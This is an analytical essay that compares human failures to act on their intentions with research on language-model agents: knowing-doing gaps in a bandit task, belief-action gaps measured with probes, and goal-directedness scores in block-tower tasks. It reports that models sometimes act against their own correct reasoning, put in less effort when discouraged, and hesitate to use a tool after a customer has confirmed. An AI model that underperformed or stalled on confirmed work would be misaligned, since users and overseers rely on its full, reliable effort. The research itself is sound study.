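People sometimes spend money on what they intend to do. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, the economists DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) examined three years of records for 7,752 members of three American health clubs. Members who chose a flat monthly fee of over $70 went 4.3 times a month on average, so they paid more than $17 a visit when they could have bought a ten-visit pass at $10 a visit. Over their whole membership, they missed out on an average of $600 in savings.

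In an earlier version of the paper, DellaVigna and Malmendier explain this mainly by overconfidence. Members expect to be more patient in the future than they will be, so they overestimate how often they will go, and they put off cancelling when their contract renews automatically. The economists mention pressure from salespeople as one of the leading alternative explanations.

A gym contract is in one way better evidence of people's ends than a questionnaire answer, because signing it costs money. But nobody asked these members what they intended, and a member who expected to go more often than they did had a mistaken belief. Members may also have thought they could get fit without the gym. The attendance records therefore show that people didn't go, but nearly everything about their ends has to be inferred.

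The delays in cancelling are more promising. Suppose a member has stopped going, intends to stop paying, and knows he will have to cancel. On most days he can leave it until tomorrow, like Raz's smoker who is still building up his resolve. But if he intends not to pay for another month, knows that today is the last day to cancel, and still forms no intention to cancel, he is means-end incoherent. The clubs' records would look the same if he had forgotten the date, or if he had decided to keep his membership and start going again in the spring.

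### Knowing a rule and not following it

In *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (1996), the psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues investigated *goal neglect*, in which a person disregards a requirement in the middle of a task although she has understood it and remembers it. For example, someone might be asked to read out the letters in the left-hand column and switch to the right-hand column whenever a plus sign appears. She can repeat the rule correctly, but when the sign appears she keeps reading from the left.

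Researchers had already described this in patients with frontal lobe damage, in whom it is extremely common. Duncan and colleagues also found it in some members of the general population. It tended to occur when the task was new, people got little feedback about their errors and they had several requirements to meet at once. Under these conditions, it was closely linked to general intelligence.

This pattern makes it unlikely that people had just stopped caring about the task. Having more rules to follow might make someone lose interest, but it is not obvious why that would be so closely linked to her general intelligence. Someone who keeps reading out letters is also evidently still trying to do what the researchers asked. So the studies of goal neglect give better evidence than the others that a person who fails to do what her end requires still has the end and knows what it requires.

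It is unclear whether the reader believes that she must switch now. Duncan and colleagues say that it feels to people as if the requirement had slipped their minds. If so, the reader could still state the rule, but she may not think "I have to switch" when the plus sign appears. Whether she is means-end incoherent depends on whether such stored knowledge counts as believing that she must act now. It also depends on how we word the last condition, since she doesn't intend to switch but hasn't refused to. Finlay could accept that she keeps her end, because he denies only that people can *knowingly* fail to intend the means. Researchers have since looked for a similar split in language models between stating a rule and following it.

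Switching columns is also part of doing the task correctly, rather than a step towards it. This probably matters little, since someone who intends to follow the instructions still has to intend to do what each one requires. But it makes the case less like Mara's, whose search is useful only because of what it would let her do next.

### Whether the end had already gone

Defenders of the strict view can say that people who fail to act have already dropped the end, and for many ordinary lapses this is probably right. Sheeran and Webb describe people having second thoughts at the moment of acting, which they call goal revision *in situ*. They also conclude that the stability of an intention, measured by asking about it twice and comparing the answers, is the best indicator of whether people will act on it. Conner and Norman similarly report that strong intentions predict behaviour better and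 are more stable over time. If the intentions that fail are mostly the ones that change, then much of the gap between intention and action may be due to people no longer intending what they told a researcher they intended.

Saying that the end had only weakened helps the strict view less, because the conditions for incoherence concern whether Mara intends to file, not how strongly she intends it. She would stop being incoherent only if her end weakened so much that she merely wished to file, or had a different end, such as filing if it takes no more than five minutes.

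Or perhaps something else outweighed the end. Mara may have compared filing with resting and decided to rest, in which case she dropped the end for tonight. But her wish to rest may instead have kept her on the sofa without her deciding anything, and then she may still have intended to file. Sheeran and Webb cite a study which found that, among people who strongly intended to keep a psychotherapy appointment, those who worried about it were less likely to go. Some of them may have decided against going, and others may have been too frightened to do what they had resolved to do, like Korsgaard's woman at the roller coaster, but we can't tell which from an attendance record.

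Finlay is right that people also regret not doing what they merely wished to do, so regret doesn't show that they kept the end. The research on *anticipated* regret, if anything, slightly favours the strict view. People who expect to regret not acting are more likely to act, and Sheeran and Webb report evidence that this is because their intentions become more stable. Expecting regret therefore seems to help by preventing changes of mind, but this doesn't show whether people who failed to act had kept their ends.

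People also avoid finding out how badly they are doing. Sheeran and Webb call this the "Ostrich Problem", and note that few people monitor their energy use at home or check their bank balances regularly. They trace it to a desire to keep a favourable view of oneself and one's progress. A man who had given up on saving would have less reason to avoid looking at his balance, but he might still wish he were saving, and that wish would be enough to make looking unpleasant.

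Self-binding is better evidence, at least of what a person intends at the time. Suppose that at breakfast Mara asks her flatmate to hide the television remote until she has filed. She would hardly bother if filing were an idle wish. But she might do it because she expects to abandon the end by the evening, so it doesn't show what she intends at ten to midnight. If she instead asks someone at ten to midnight to drag her off the sofa, she clearly still has the end. But asking is itself a means of getting herself to file, so it is no longer clear that she is incoherent.

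The strict view less easily explains why people go straight back to a task once an obstacle has gone, as Mara did when her flatmate found the form. But a study that measures intentions in March and behaviour in April will miss this. Researchers would have to question people just before a deadline about what they still intend to achieve, what they think it requires and whether they intend to do that. They could then remove a small obstacle and see whether people acted at once. One problem is that the questions themselves might prompt people to act.

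Without a study like that, the evidence mostly supports the weaker claim that people are disposed to act on their ends but sometimes fail to. Forgetting, goal neglect and the effects of planning make it implausible that every lapse is a change of mind. But in those cases people may not have realised that the moment to act had come, and Finlay's claim is about people who do realise it. The best reason to think he is wrong about them is still that his explanation of cases like Mara's is so strained, and these studies add only a little support.

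### Whether incoherence costs anything

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016) looked for evidence that incoherence harms people and found very little. The best-known argument that it does is the *money pump*. Suppose a man prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, and will pay a penny each time to swap what he has for something he prefers. A trader could keep offering him swaps until he had no money left. Arkes and colleagues reviewed 107 articles on the subject and found no demonstration of anyone being exploited this way.

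They also looked at *preference reversals*, in which someone chooses one lottery over another but puts a higher price on the one she rejected. Suppose she chooses lottery A over lottery B, but values A at $3 and B at $5. A trader could sell her B for $5, swap it for A, which she prefers, and then buy A back for $3, leaving her $2 poorer and without a ticket. Of the 1,036 articles they found, only four tested whether people lost money through such trades. People learned quickly; in one experiment, the rate of reversals started at 33 per cent, halved after three rounds of trading and fell below 5 per cent after the ninth.

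Arkes and colleagues asked a mailing list of about 1,000 researchers for examples of incoherence making people poorer, less healthy or less accurate. They received ten suggestions and thought only one deserved a closer look. They warn that the lack of evidence doesn't show that incoherence is harmless, since researchers may have thought the harm too obvious to test.

They also cite cases in which coherence didn't help. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) asked 125 academics, nearly all of them economists, about a screening test for prostate cancer. The consistency of a person's probability estimates did not correlate with their accuracy, and the most consistent economist had the least accurate beliefs. In another experiment, with more than 800 participants, people whose preferences were inconsistent over time earned more on average than people with consistent preferences.

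Arkes and colleagues list the rules they have in mind, including rules of logic, rules of probability and requirements that preferences be consistent. The list includes no rule about taking the means to one's ends, so none of this directly concerns Mara's kind of incoherence. Their own alternative, *ecological rationality*, even depends on something like such a rule. To judge how someone decides, they identify her goal and the strategies available to her, then ask which strategy is likely to reach the goal in her circumstances. Someone who knows which strategy will work and doesn't use it would do badly by this test.

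So means-end incoherence is bad for people in one way, because it can keep them from achieving an end. If Mara is right that she needs the form, she won't file without it. But someone who misses one end isn't necessarily worse off overall. A woman who plans to poison her boss but never gets round to buying the poison is better off for it.

They also argue that full coherence is beyond anyone's powers. A person with 3,000 beliefs would have to check 4,498,500 pairs to rule out conflicts. At one second a pair, this would take about 156 eight-hour days, not the more than six years they give, but that is still long enough to show that nobody does it. The means-end norm doesn't require checking every pair, though. Mara only has to compare one intention with what she already believes it requires, and she has probably done that several times since supper.

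Some evidence points the other way. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) ran a large experiment to measure how closely people's choices fit a single consistent set of preferences. People whose consistency was one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 per cent more household wealth. This was a correlation, so some other trait may explain both, and consistency among choices is again different from taking necessary means. Philosophers such as Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have also argued that agents who can't be fully coherent benefit from being closer to coherence, because it makes them less exploitable by bets. Their argument is about what could happen to such agents, while Arkes and colleagues were asking what actually happens to them.

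The gym members are a more awkward case for them. Inconsistency over time is on their list of supposed fallacies, but none of the search terms they report seems designed to find it, and DellaVigna and Malmendier's explanation combines it with overconfidence. The members lost money, many of them month after month. But a member who knew how rarely he would go could have bought the ten-visit pass and saved most of that money without exercising more. His loss therefore seems to come more from misjudging how often he would go than from failing to take the means to his ends.

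## Whether language-model agents act against what they know

Researchers can study the moment of choice more easily in language models than in people. A psychologist who wants to know what a gym member intended at six o'clock on Tuesday has to ask him on another day, or interrupt him and perhaps prompt him to go. With a language model, researchers can save the full input it had when it chose an action and ask it questions about that moment in separate runs, without affecting the original choice. They can also read part of what the model represents from its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text.

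Experiments of this kind have found a *knowing-doing gap*, in which a model fails to choose the action that its own correct reasoning or answers point to. Mara shows a similar gap when she knows that she needs the form and stays on the sofa, but she is incoherent only if she believes, at that moment, that she must now decide to look. The same condition applies to a model, which may get the facts right without concluding from them that any particular action is necessary. In that case it has reasoned badly, but it has not failed to take a means it believes necessary.

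### Working out one button and pressing another

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma2 27B a simple gambling task. The model has 50 presses to collect as much reward as it can from a row of coloured buttons. Each button gives a random reward around its own average, which the model isn't told. The model has to divide its presses between buttons that have given high rewards and buttons it hasn't tried, since one of those may be better.

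A standard rule for such tasks, called *upper confidence bound*, is to press the button with the highest score. A button's score is its average payout so far plus a bonus of √(2 ln *t* / *n*), where *t* is the total number of presses and *n* is the number of presses of that button. The bonus is infinite for an untried button, so a player following the rule tries every button once before repeating any. Schmied and colleagues told the model to write down the rule, work out the scores and act on them. They counted its reasoning as correct if the button with the highest score in its calculations was the one with the highest true score.

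The model's reasoning was correct 87 per cent of the time, but it made the optimal choice in only 21 per cent of cases. In 58 per cent it made the *greedy* choice, which is the best-scoring button among those it has already tried. The paper's introduction gives the greedy share as 64 per cent instead, and it isn't clear whether 58 and 21 are percentages of the correct cases or of all decisions.

Schmied and colleagues quote one of the model's answers. The model had pressed the blue button four times and the green one seven times, and it gave them scores of about 1.17 and 1.47. It gave every other button an infinite score and wrote that it would explore those later. It then wrote that green had the highest score, and pressed green.

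By its own scores, the model should have pressed an untried button. But if we go by the sentence just before its choice, it pressed the button it took to be highest, and its mistake was to treat 1.47 as more than infinity. On that reading, it is more like Carroll's Tortoise, who accepts the premises but doesn't draw the conclusion, than like Mara. Its remark about exploring later also suggests that it was putting off the untried buttons. The instruction was to follow the rule at every press, but a player who only wants a high total can leave the other buttons for a few turns without being incoherent, as Raz could put off his choice between the bus and the underground. We can't tell from one printed answer how many of the other failures were like this.

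Schmied and colleagues then trained two smaller versions of the model with reinforcement learning, which strengthens the reasoning and choices that led to higher payouts. After training, both models' rewards came closer to a perfect player's. The smaller one increased the share of buttons it tried by 12 per cent. It also became less likely to copy whichever button appeared most often in its record. When the record contained few repetitions, such copying fell from 70 to 35 per cent of its choices.

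Schmied and colleagues say that the training narrowed the knowing-doing gap, but they measured it only in the 27B model and report no measurement after training. Better play isn't enough to show that the gap narrowed, because a model can learn to press untried buttons without making any more use of its own calculations. In fact, one of the most effective changes was a reward bonus for each untried button the model pressed, which raised the share of buttons it tried from 50 to 70 per cent.

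Another possible remedy resembles the if-then plans that help people act on their intentions. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PaperGuide*, describe small models that search scientific papers, correctly work out that the answer is probably in a different section, and then repeat the same search. When they trained models to draft a plan and then follow it, the models became more efficient without losing accuracy. Wang and colleagues think the knowing-doing gap explains the useless searches, but they didn't measure how often a search went against the model's own conclusions, so this remains a guess.

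### Asking about the facts and the action separately

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied the gap on a much larger scale in *Reading Right, Acting Wrong*. They tested seventeen fast models, which pick an action from a list in a single pass without writing any reasoning, and compared them with GPT-6.1 Sol, a reasoning model from OpenAI.

Each test starts from a saved moment in the middle of a task, such as a simulated household robot putting a clean mug on a shelf. The model gets the goal, a record of what the robot has done and seen, and every action now open to it, sometimes thirty or more. One question asks for the next action, and others ask about facts such as where the robot is, what it is holding and whether its last action worked. The model answers each question separately, without seeing the others or its answers to them. Li and colleagues did this for 19,663 moments, which they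 call states, taken from household tasks, grid worlds, cooking games, customer service and a few other settings. An action is right if it is in a set of acceptable actions that Li and colleagues worked out from what the agent had seen so far.

These are the results for GPT-6.1 Sol, as percentages of all states:

| | Action right | Action wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All facts right | 84.4 | 9.9 |
| At least one fact wrong | 4.0 | 1.7 |

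The model took the wrong action in 11.6 per cent of states, 9.9 per cent after reading the facts correctly and 1.7 per cent after misreading them. About 85 per cent of its wrong actions therefore followed a correct reading. For JEV, a fast commercial model, the share was 73 per cent.

About 85 per cent of GPT-6.1 Sol's errors followed a correct reading of the facts. This mostly reflects how seldom the model misreads anything, and it doesn't show that these models mostly ignore what they know. GPT-6.1 Sol got all the facts right in 94.3 per cent of states, so if its reading had nothing to do with its choices, we would expect about 94 per cent of its errors to follow a correct reading. It chose wrongly in 30 per cent of the states it misread, compared with 10.5 per cent of the states it read correctly.

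Many of the 9.9 per cent also weren't really errors, because the set of acceptable actions had been too narrow. In the three simulated environments, Li and colleagues could calculate the consequences of every action exactly. Among the supposed errors that GPT-6.1 Sol made after reading correctly, its chosen action was as good as any other in 34 per cent of the household cases, 64 per cent of the grid-world cases and 96 per cent of the cooking cases.

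In some customer-service states, the expected action was to use a tool, typically to make a change the customer had just confirmed. GPT-6.1 Sol instead wrote back to the customer in 16.7 per cent of these states and looked something up again in another 5.3 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute this to caution. An agent that double-checks before changing someone's booking isn't obviously failing to take the means to its ends, because avoiding a wrong change may be one of those ends.

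In 141 states, all fourteen of the reasonably accurate fast models got every fact right and the action wrong. Random slips would be expected to produce no such states, so something about these must make them hard. GPT-6.1 Sol chose correctly in only 40 per cent of them. The right action may be hard to work out from the facts, or it may depend on a fact the questions didn't cover.

### When the facts settle the action

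Li and colleagues have a test for whether the questions cover enough. In each of two kitchens, the robot could be standing at the sink, holding nothing, having just turned off the tap. In one kitchen it saw the mug in a cupboard earlier, and in the other it saw the mug on the table. If the questions cover only the robot's position, its hands and its last action, the correct answers are the same in both kitchens, but the right next action is different. A model could therefore answer every question correctly without its answers determining where the robot should go.

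To apply the test, researchers group the states that share the same correct answers and check whether at least one action is acceptable in every state in the group. If *G*(*s*) is the set of acceptable actions in state *s*, the sets *G*(*s*) for the whole group must have a member in common. Comparing states two at a time isn't enough. Suppose the acceptable actions are "open" and "take" in one state, "take" and "wait" in another, and "open" and "wait" in a third. Any two of these states share an acceptable action, but no action is acceptable in all three. The test depends only on the questions, so researchers can apply it before any model has answered them.

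The ordinary states generally don't pass, so Li and colleagues built 1,200 that do. Each contains four ordered rules and an instruction to apply the first whose condition holds, or to take a default action if none does. A refund policy, for instance, might require escalating the case if the item is damaged, and otherwise giving a refund if the order is recent. The record establishes the four facts the rules depend on and four irrelevant facts that might suggest another action. Anyone who knows the four relevant facts and applies the rules correctly will reach the right action.

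JEV answered the questions about the relevant facts almost perfectly. It chose the right action every time when given a list of the facts without the record, but only 79 per cent of the time when it had to work from the record. In about half of its 251 errors, it skipped a rule that applied and followed a later one whose condition was also true. In most of the others, it acted on a fact that was true but irrelevant.

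Li and colleagues found an easy repair, which was to have a short program apply the rules to JEV's own answers to the factual questions. The program chose the right action 99.6 per cent of the time. With three other fast models, the same method was right between 96.5 and 100 per cent of the time. Adding JEV's answers to the record and letting JEV choose again worked nearly as well, at 96.8 per cent.

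I think it overstates the case to say that JEV knew what to do all along. It could supply each fact when asked, but until the program combined them, nothing had drawn the conclusion that, say, the second rule applied. A person can likewise know that the library shuts at five on Fridays, that today is Friday and that it is now half past five, and still set off to return a book because she hasn't put the three facts together. And since JEV can only pick from a list, its choice of action is also the only sign of which action it takes to be right, so we can't show that it believes one action is required while choosing another.

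GPT-6.1 Sol did better on these states, with 93 per cent right. It got all four relevant facts right in only 26 of its 86 errors (30 per cent), compared with 85 per cent on the ordinary states. Giving it its own answers didn't help, because the answers repeated its misreadings. Where the questions are good enough to support a diagnosis, most of the reasoning model's errors involve a false belief. This is a reason not to take the 85 per cent at face value, though it doesn't prove that the same is true of ordinary states, which are less tidy.

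The study's best evidence that a model can read something and act as if it hadn't comes from customer-service tasks. Li and colleagues changed one field in a customer's record so that the company's policy called for a different action. JEV and three other fast models answered every factual question about the changed records correctly. Yet in 83 matched comparisons, they switched actions after only 22 to 57 per cent of the changes. This resembles goal neglect in people. The factual questions covered the record and whether policy permitted an action, so ignorance is a less likely explanation here. However, a model could know that an action is permitted without having worked out that it is the one required.

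### Naming the next step

Most household tasks have no list of rules for a program to apply. On ordinary states, giving the fast models the correct answers to the factual questions usually improved their choices by only about 3 to 7 percentage points. Li and colleagues therefore looked for what else the models lacked. For 644 household states, they worked out everything a planner would need, such as where each useful object was last seen and which places the robot had already searched. They also worked out the next *sub-goal*, such as fetching a needed object or taking it to an appliance.

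JEV by itself chose correctly in 71.6 per cent of these states. The extra facts raised this by 5.3 percentage points, whereas the next sub-goal raised it by 16.3. With both, JEV reached 92.9 per cent.

This is closer to means and ends, because fetching the mug is a means to getting it onto the shelf. JEV made 183 errors without help. In 41 per cent of them, it had the facts right but named the wrong sub-goal when asked, so it was mistaken about the means rather than incoherent. In another 37 per cent, or about 68 decisions, it got both the facts and the sub-goal right in separate questions but still chose the wrong action. These cases are the most like Mara's, though the model may have misjudged which action would carry out the sub-goal. Gemma-4-31B, another of the models, often did so. When it had both the facts and the sub-goal, most of its remaining errors were the right kind of action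 on the wrong object.

GPT-6.1 Sol gained almost nothing from the sub-goal, since it was already right 95.3 per cent of the time. More surprisingly, it named the sub-goal that Li and colleagues expected in only 35.2 per cent of states, so it can't usually have reached its good choices by first settling on that sub-goal. A model's answer to a question about the means therefore isn't necessarily the belief that guides its action. This makes the 68 decisions harder to interpret too, because JEV may have answered correctly when asked about the sub-goal even though no such answer played a part in its choice.

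All these results concern single choices from saved records, so they can't show whether an agent that left the task would have returned to it a step later, as the person baking a cake does after checking on the cat, or how much effort it would have made.

### Putting a number on the mismatch

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's beliefs from its activations instead of relying on its answers. The model was gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model from OpenAI that anyone can download and inspect. On a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text characters, it had to pick up a key, open a locked door and reach a goal square. At each step it saw the whole map, wrote out some reasoning and moved left, right, up or down. Okcu and colleagues recorded 200 attempts, with a total of 3,194 decisions.

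Okcu and colleagues estimated what the model believed by training *probes*, small programs that predict from the model's activations where it is on the grid, whether it has the key and whether the door is open. Together the probes give a probability for each possible state. The researchers estimated what the model valued using inverse reinforcement learning. They looked for the values that would make its moves most likely, assuming that it tends to move to whichever neighbouring state it values more.

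The *belief-action gap* is the expected value that the model loses by its action, compared with the best action given its estimated beliefs and values:

*R* = max over *a′* of E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a′*))] − E[*g*(*T*(*s*, *a*))]

Here *a* is the move the model made, *a′* ranges over the four moves, *T*(*s*, *a*) is the state that move *a* leads to from state *s*, and *g* is the estimated value of that state. E is an average over the states the model might be in, weighted by their probabilities according to the probes.

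Suppose the probes give an 80 per cent probability to one square and 20 per cent to another. From the first square, moving up leads to a state worth 2 and moving left to one worth 1. From the second, moving up leads to a state worth 0 and moving left to one worth 1. The expected value is then 1.6 for moving up and 1 for moving left. If the other two moves are worse and the model goes left, the gap is 0.6. If it goes up, the gap is zero, even if it is really on the second square and would have done better to go left. Acting on a false belief therefore doesn't by itself widen the gap. Unlike the four conditions for means-end incoherence, the gap also comes in degrees for a single act.

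Okcu and colleagues compared the model's moves after reasoning with the moves it made when they forced it to answer at once. Reasoning improved the model's moves, cutting the average gap from 0.467 to 0.268, but the beliefs that the probes decoded became less certain. Their entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread over different states, rose from 1.494 to 2.085. For states absent from the probes' training data, the probes identified the exact square 34.8 per cent of the time before reasoning and 13.1 per cent afterwards.

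Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can bring actions into line with beliefs without sharpening the beliefs. That may be right, but vaguer beliefs alone can also shrink the gap. If the model thinks it could be on any of a dozen squares, each move is good from some of them and bad from others, so the average values of the four moves tend to be closer together and a poor choice seems less bad. Okcu and colleagues also calculated how much the model would gain from knowing exactly where it was, and this rose from 0.214 to 0.314, offsetting about half of the fall in the gap. They also estimated the values of the moves separately before and after reasoning, so the two gaps may not be on quite the same scale.

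The probes read only the last three tokens (words or pieces of words) of the prompt or of the reasoning. By the end of its reasoning, the model is about to name a direction and may no longer need to keep track of its square in those last tokens. In that case, the probes are reading the wrong tokens, and the model's beliefs about where it is haven't become vaguer.

### Walking into a wall

The clearest mismatches in the study don't depend on any of this analysis. In three decisions, the model tried to move into a wall. When Okcu and colleagues showed it the same map in a separate run and asked whether the square in that direction was a wall, it correctly answered yes all three times. Moving into a wall leaves the model where it was, so the move can't have been a roundabout way of reaching the goal.

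Okcu and colleagues offer these three decisions, out of 3,194, only as illustrations. They also checked more widely whether the model's reports changed when its choices did. They interrupted its reasoning at many points, made it name a move and, in a smaller set of decisions, asked it six questions about its current situation. The preferred move changed 682 times in that set. At least one of the six answers went from right to wrong, or from wrong to right, in only 14 of those changes. The model went from a good move to a bad one 161 times, and all six answers stayed correct in 66 of those cases. So its choices often got worse while it could still report these facts about its situation accurately.

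But asking "Is there a wall above you?" draws attention to the wall. If Mara's sister rings to ask whether the form is still missing, Mara will say that it is, but this doesn't show that she was thinking about the form before the call. Similarly, a model that answers in a separate run can find the wall on the map when a question points to it, but it may not have registered the wall when it made its move. Okcu and colleagues acknowledge this, so they leave the model's answers out of the gap.

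One of their comparisons suggests that the worry is justified. For 15 decisions, the model correctly answered every question about which neighbouring squares were walls. The probes, which read the activations from the original decision, were right between 73 and 100 per cent of the time, depending on the direction and on whether they read the activations before or after reasoning. The probes may be imperfect, or some of what the model could report may have been absent from its activations when it acted. If it was absent, the model was not means-end incoherent. Answers from a separate run can't settle whether it was incoherent.

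Activations from the original run avoid this difficulty, but information can be present in them without affecting what the model does. Okcu and colleagues found that the activations predicted quite well how settled the model was on a move. Yet when they pushed the activations in a direction associated with a particular move, the model made that move only 3.6 per cent of the time, no more often than after a random push. Changing the written reasoning had far more effect. Adding a single sentence that recommended the model's second choice usually switched its preference, and did so in 62.5 per cent of cases even when the model had been at least 95 per cent settled on its eventual move. Researchers can therefore read something from a model's activations without having found what controls its behaviour. But the pushes targeted the choice of move, so they don't show that the decoded beliefs about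 walls and keys had no effect.

### Values inferred from the choices they are meant to judge

The values are harder to trust than the beliefs. Interpretationists already faced the problem that they can attribute to Mara an end that fits whatever she does. An observer who inferred her values only from her evenings on the sofa would conclude that she valued the sofa highly. If a few evenings didn't fit, Mara might have acted against her values, but it would be just as reasonable to think the observer had got those values slightly wrong.

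Like an observer, Okcu and colleagues inferred the model's values from the same kind of choices they then used to measure the gap. These values don't predict the model's behaviour very well. In states not used for fitting, they predicted 29.2 per cent of its moves before reasoning and 45.2 per cent after, while guessing at random among four moves would get 25 per cent right. A large gap could therefore mean that the model acts against its values, that its moves are partly random, or that the method failed to identify its values. The gap shrinks after reasoning, but this may be partly because the inferred values fit the later moves better.

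Another of their experiments is more informative because it uses a standard that doesn't come from the model's behaviour. On a related grid with four rooms, they used the model's activations to predict both the moves it made and the moves that lie on a shortest path to the goal. They predicted the model's own moves only 45.4 per cent of the time, but the shortest-path moves 96 per cent of the time. The activations evidently contained enough information to work out good moves, but the model often made other ones. This is a failure to take the means to its ends only if reaching the goal square by a short path was the model's end, and not just the task somebody had set it.

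## How fully models pursue the goals they are given

People can also pursue an end half-heartedly, as Mara does if she opens one drawer and goes back to the sofa. To tell how hard she is trying, we would have to compare what she does with what she can do.

### Comparing results with abilities

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, make this comparison for language models. Their *goal-directedness score*, or GD, is how far a model's result lies between random behaviour (0) and full use of its measured capabilities (1):

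GD = (E[*R*] − E[*R*₀]) / (E[*R*ₘₐₓ] − E[*R*₀])

Here *R* is the model's result on a task, *R*₀ is the result of choosing actions at random, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the result of the best strategy available to an agent with the model's capabilities. E is an average over many attempts.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of four blocks. Two blocks are 9 centimetres high and two are 5, but the model can find this out only by measuring them. Picking two at random gives a tower of 14 centimetres on average. When measuring is all the model has to do, it measures well enough that it could always build the 18-centimetre tower. But it builds that tower only three times out of four, and otherwise puts a short block on a tall one, which makes 14 centimetres. Its towers average 17 centimetres, so its score is (17 − 14) / (18 − 14) = 0.75.

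A weaker model can get a higher score. Suppose another model measures so badly that it would average only 16 even if it did its best. If it does average 16, its score is (16 − 14) / (16 − 14) = 1. Its towers are shorter than the first model's, but it makes full use of its ability. A score above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated the model's abilities.

Because the score is an average, it doesn't show what happened in any one attempt. The first model may have measured carefully three times and not done so the fourth time, much as Mara filed nine returns out of ten. Or it may have made a moderate effort every time, as she does when she opens only one drawer. Both patterns can produce a score of 0.75, but only the second shows that a single pursuit can be partial.

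### Building towers from blocks

The experiment used three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Every measurement had a random error, typically about a tenth of the block's height. Everitt and colleagues told the models that the readings were noisy and that they could take as many as they liked. They also tested how well each model could measure by giving it a separate task, in which it only had to estimate the height of one block. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size as the model's in that task and always chose the two blocks it estimated to be tallest.

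In a second task, the model received the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In a third, it also had to build the towers, while a fifth of its actions went wrong and passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupted it. The fourth task was the same as the third, except that the model also had to measure the blocks.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, several generations ago. Most of them didn't make full use of their capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short only on the two tasks that involved measuring, and the shortfalls were small enough to be due to chance.

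Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was only one step of a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take multiple measurements, and then wrote that it would proceed for now. The towers it built were not the best available. This closely resembles Mara's case, but thinking you should probably measure again is weaker than believing you will fail otherwise, and a single reading of each block is sometimes enough.

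Taking fewer measurements isn't always a fault. In another run, the same model measured each of four blocks once, took three more readings of the two that seemed tallest, and built the best possible tower. It didn't need to know exactly how short the other two were. GD doesn't penalise this, because it depends on the tower's height, not the number of measurements.

The length of the conversations can't fully explain why the models did worse on larger tasks. Everitt and colleagues tested this by taking the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single conversation, asking for the height of each block before asking for the tower. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves.

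A more serious possibility is that the models are bad at judging when they have measured enough. *CaRT* (2025) treats this as a skill that language models have trouble learning, and proposes a way to train it. The tower task requires a model to decide when it knows enough to choose between blocks. None of the separate tasks tests that decision, since the one-block task only requires a model to decide when it knows one block's height. A model could therefore get a low score while trying as hard as it can.

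The score can also be too high. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that they assume models need less goal-directedness to do well on small tasks than on large ones. If a model is equally careless on both, they will underestimate its abilities, and its score will be close to 1. GD therefore detects only the carelessness that a larger task adds.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The ranking was also similar, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, when Everitt and colleagues counted measurements in the one-block task and when they made a tower collapse to see whether the model would rebuild it. The ranking did not simply reflect ability, since GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than the other models when they first had to decide which tower to build. So GD seems to measure a fairly stable difference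 between models, at least in this one simulated world of blocks.

### Encouraging and discouraging a model

Everitt and colleagues also told Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it", which improved its results on the first task. Telling it that its answer didn't matter, "so why bother", made its results worse, especially with five blocks. Even with encouragement, the model did much worse than its measured abilities allowed.

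Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tried ten such prompts on five models released at about the same time, including GPT-4o. Prompts that called a task meaningless or futile reliably led to shorter answers. Another language model judged these answers worse and rated them as showing less effort. Offers of money, threats and appeals to purpose had mixed effects.

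A discouraged model may be pursuing a different end, rather than the same end less fully. An employee whose manager says a report doesn't matter may sensibly write a shorter one, because she has learned something about what the manager wants. The effect of encouragement is better evidence of half-heartedness, since "really go for it" adds nothing to the instruction to build the tallest tower possible.

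Newer models still sometimes gather too little information. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) reports scores of only 61.7 to 62.7 for how well GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 acquire the evidence a task requires. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents had fifty rounds to delegate work to one of two other agents. They usually settled on one within the first few rounds, sometimes the worse one, and didn't reconsider. But these results measure performance and, unlike GD, don't compare what a model did with what it could have done, so they can't show whether the newer models pursue their goals more fully than those of early 2025.

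### A useless key and a blurred map

GD takes into account a model's abilities but not what it believes when it acts. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both behaviour and beliefs. They used gpt-oss-20b, the same model in which Okcu and colleagues measured the belief-action gap, and again had it move one step at a time to a goal square, on a grid it could see in full. In grids without inner walls, every move it made was on a shortest path. In the most maze-like grids, only 66.6 per cent of its moves were.

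Arghal and colleagues then reflected the grids, rotated them, flipped them along the diagonal, or swapped the start and the goal, none of which made the grids harder. These changes made no statistically significant difference to the model's performance. This is some evidence that the goal's position guides the model's moves, since a habit of moving up or right would have failed on many of the altered grids.

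In another version, the model had to fetch a key to unlock a door that blocked its way to the goal. It reached the goal in every run, and 98.7 per cent of its moves were optimal. This is a clear case of a model reliably taking a necessary means to its goal.

Arghal and colleagues next removed the door but left the key, which was now useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and the key lay on one of them, the model picked it up in 67.3 per cent of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than on the same grids without a key (71.4 per cent compared with 75.5), but with about a hundred runs of each kind, the difference could easily be due to chance.

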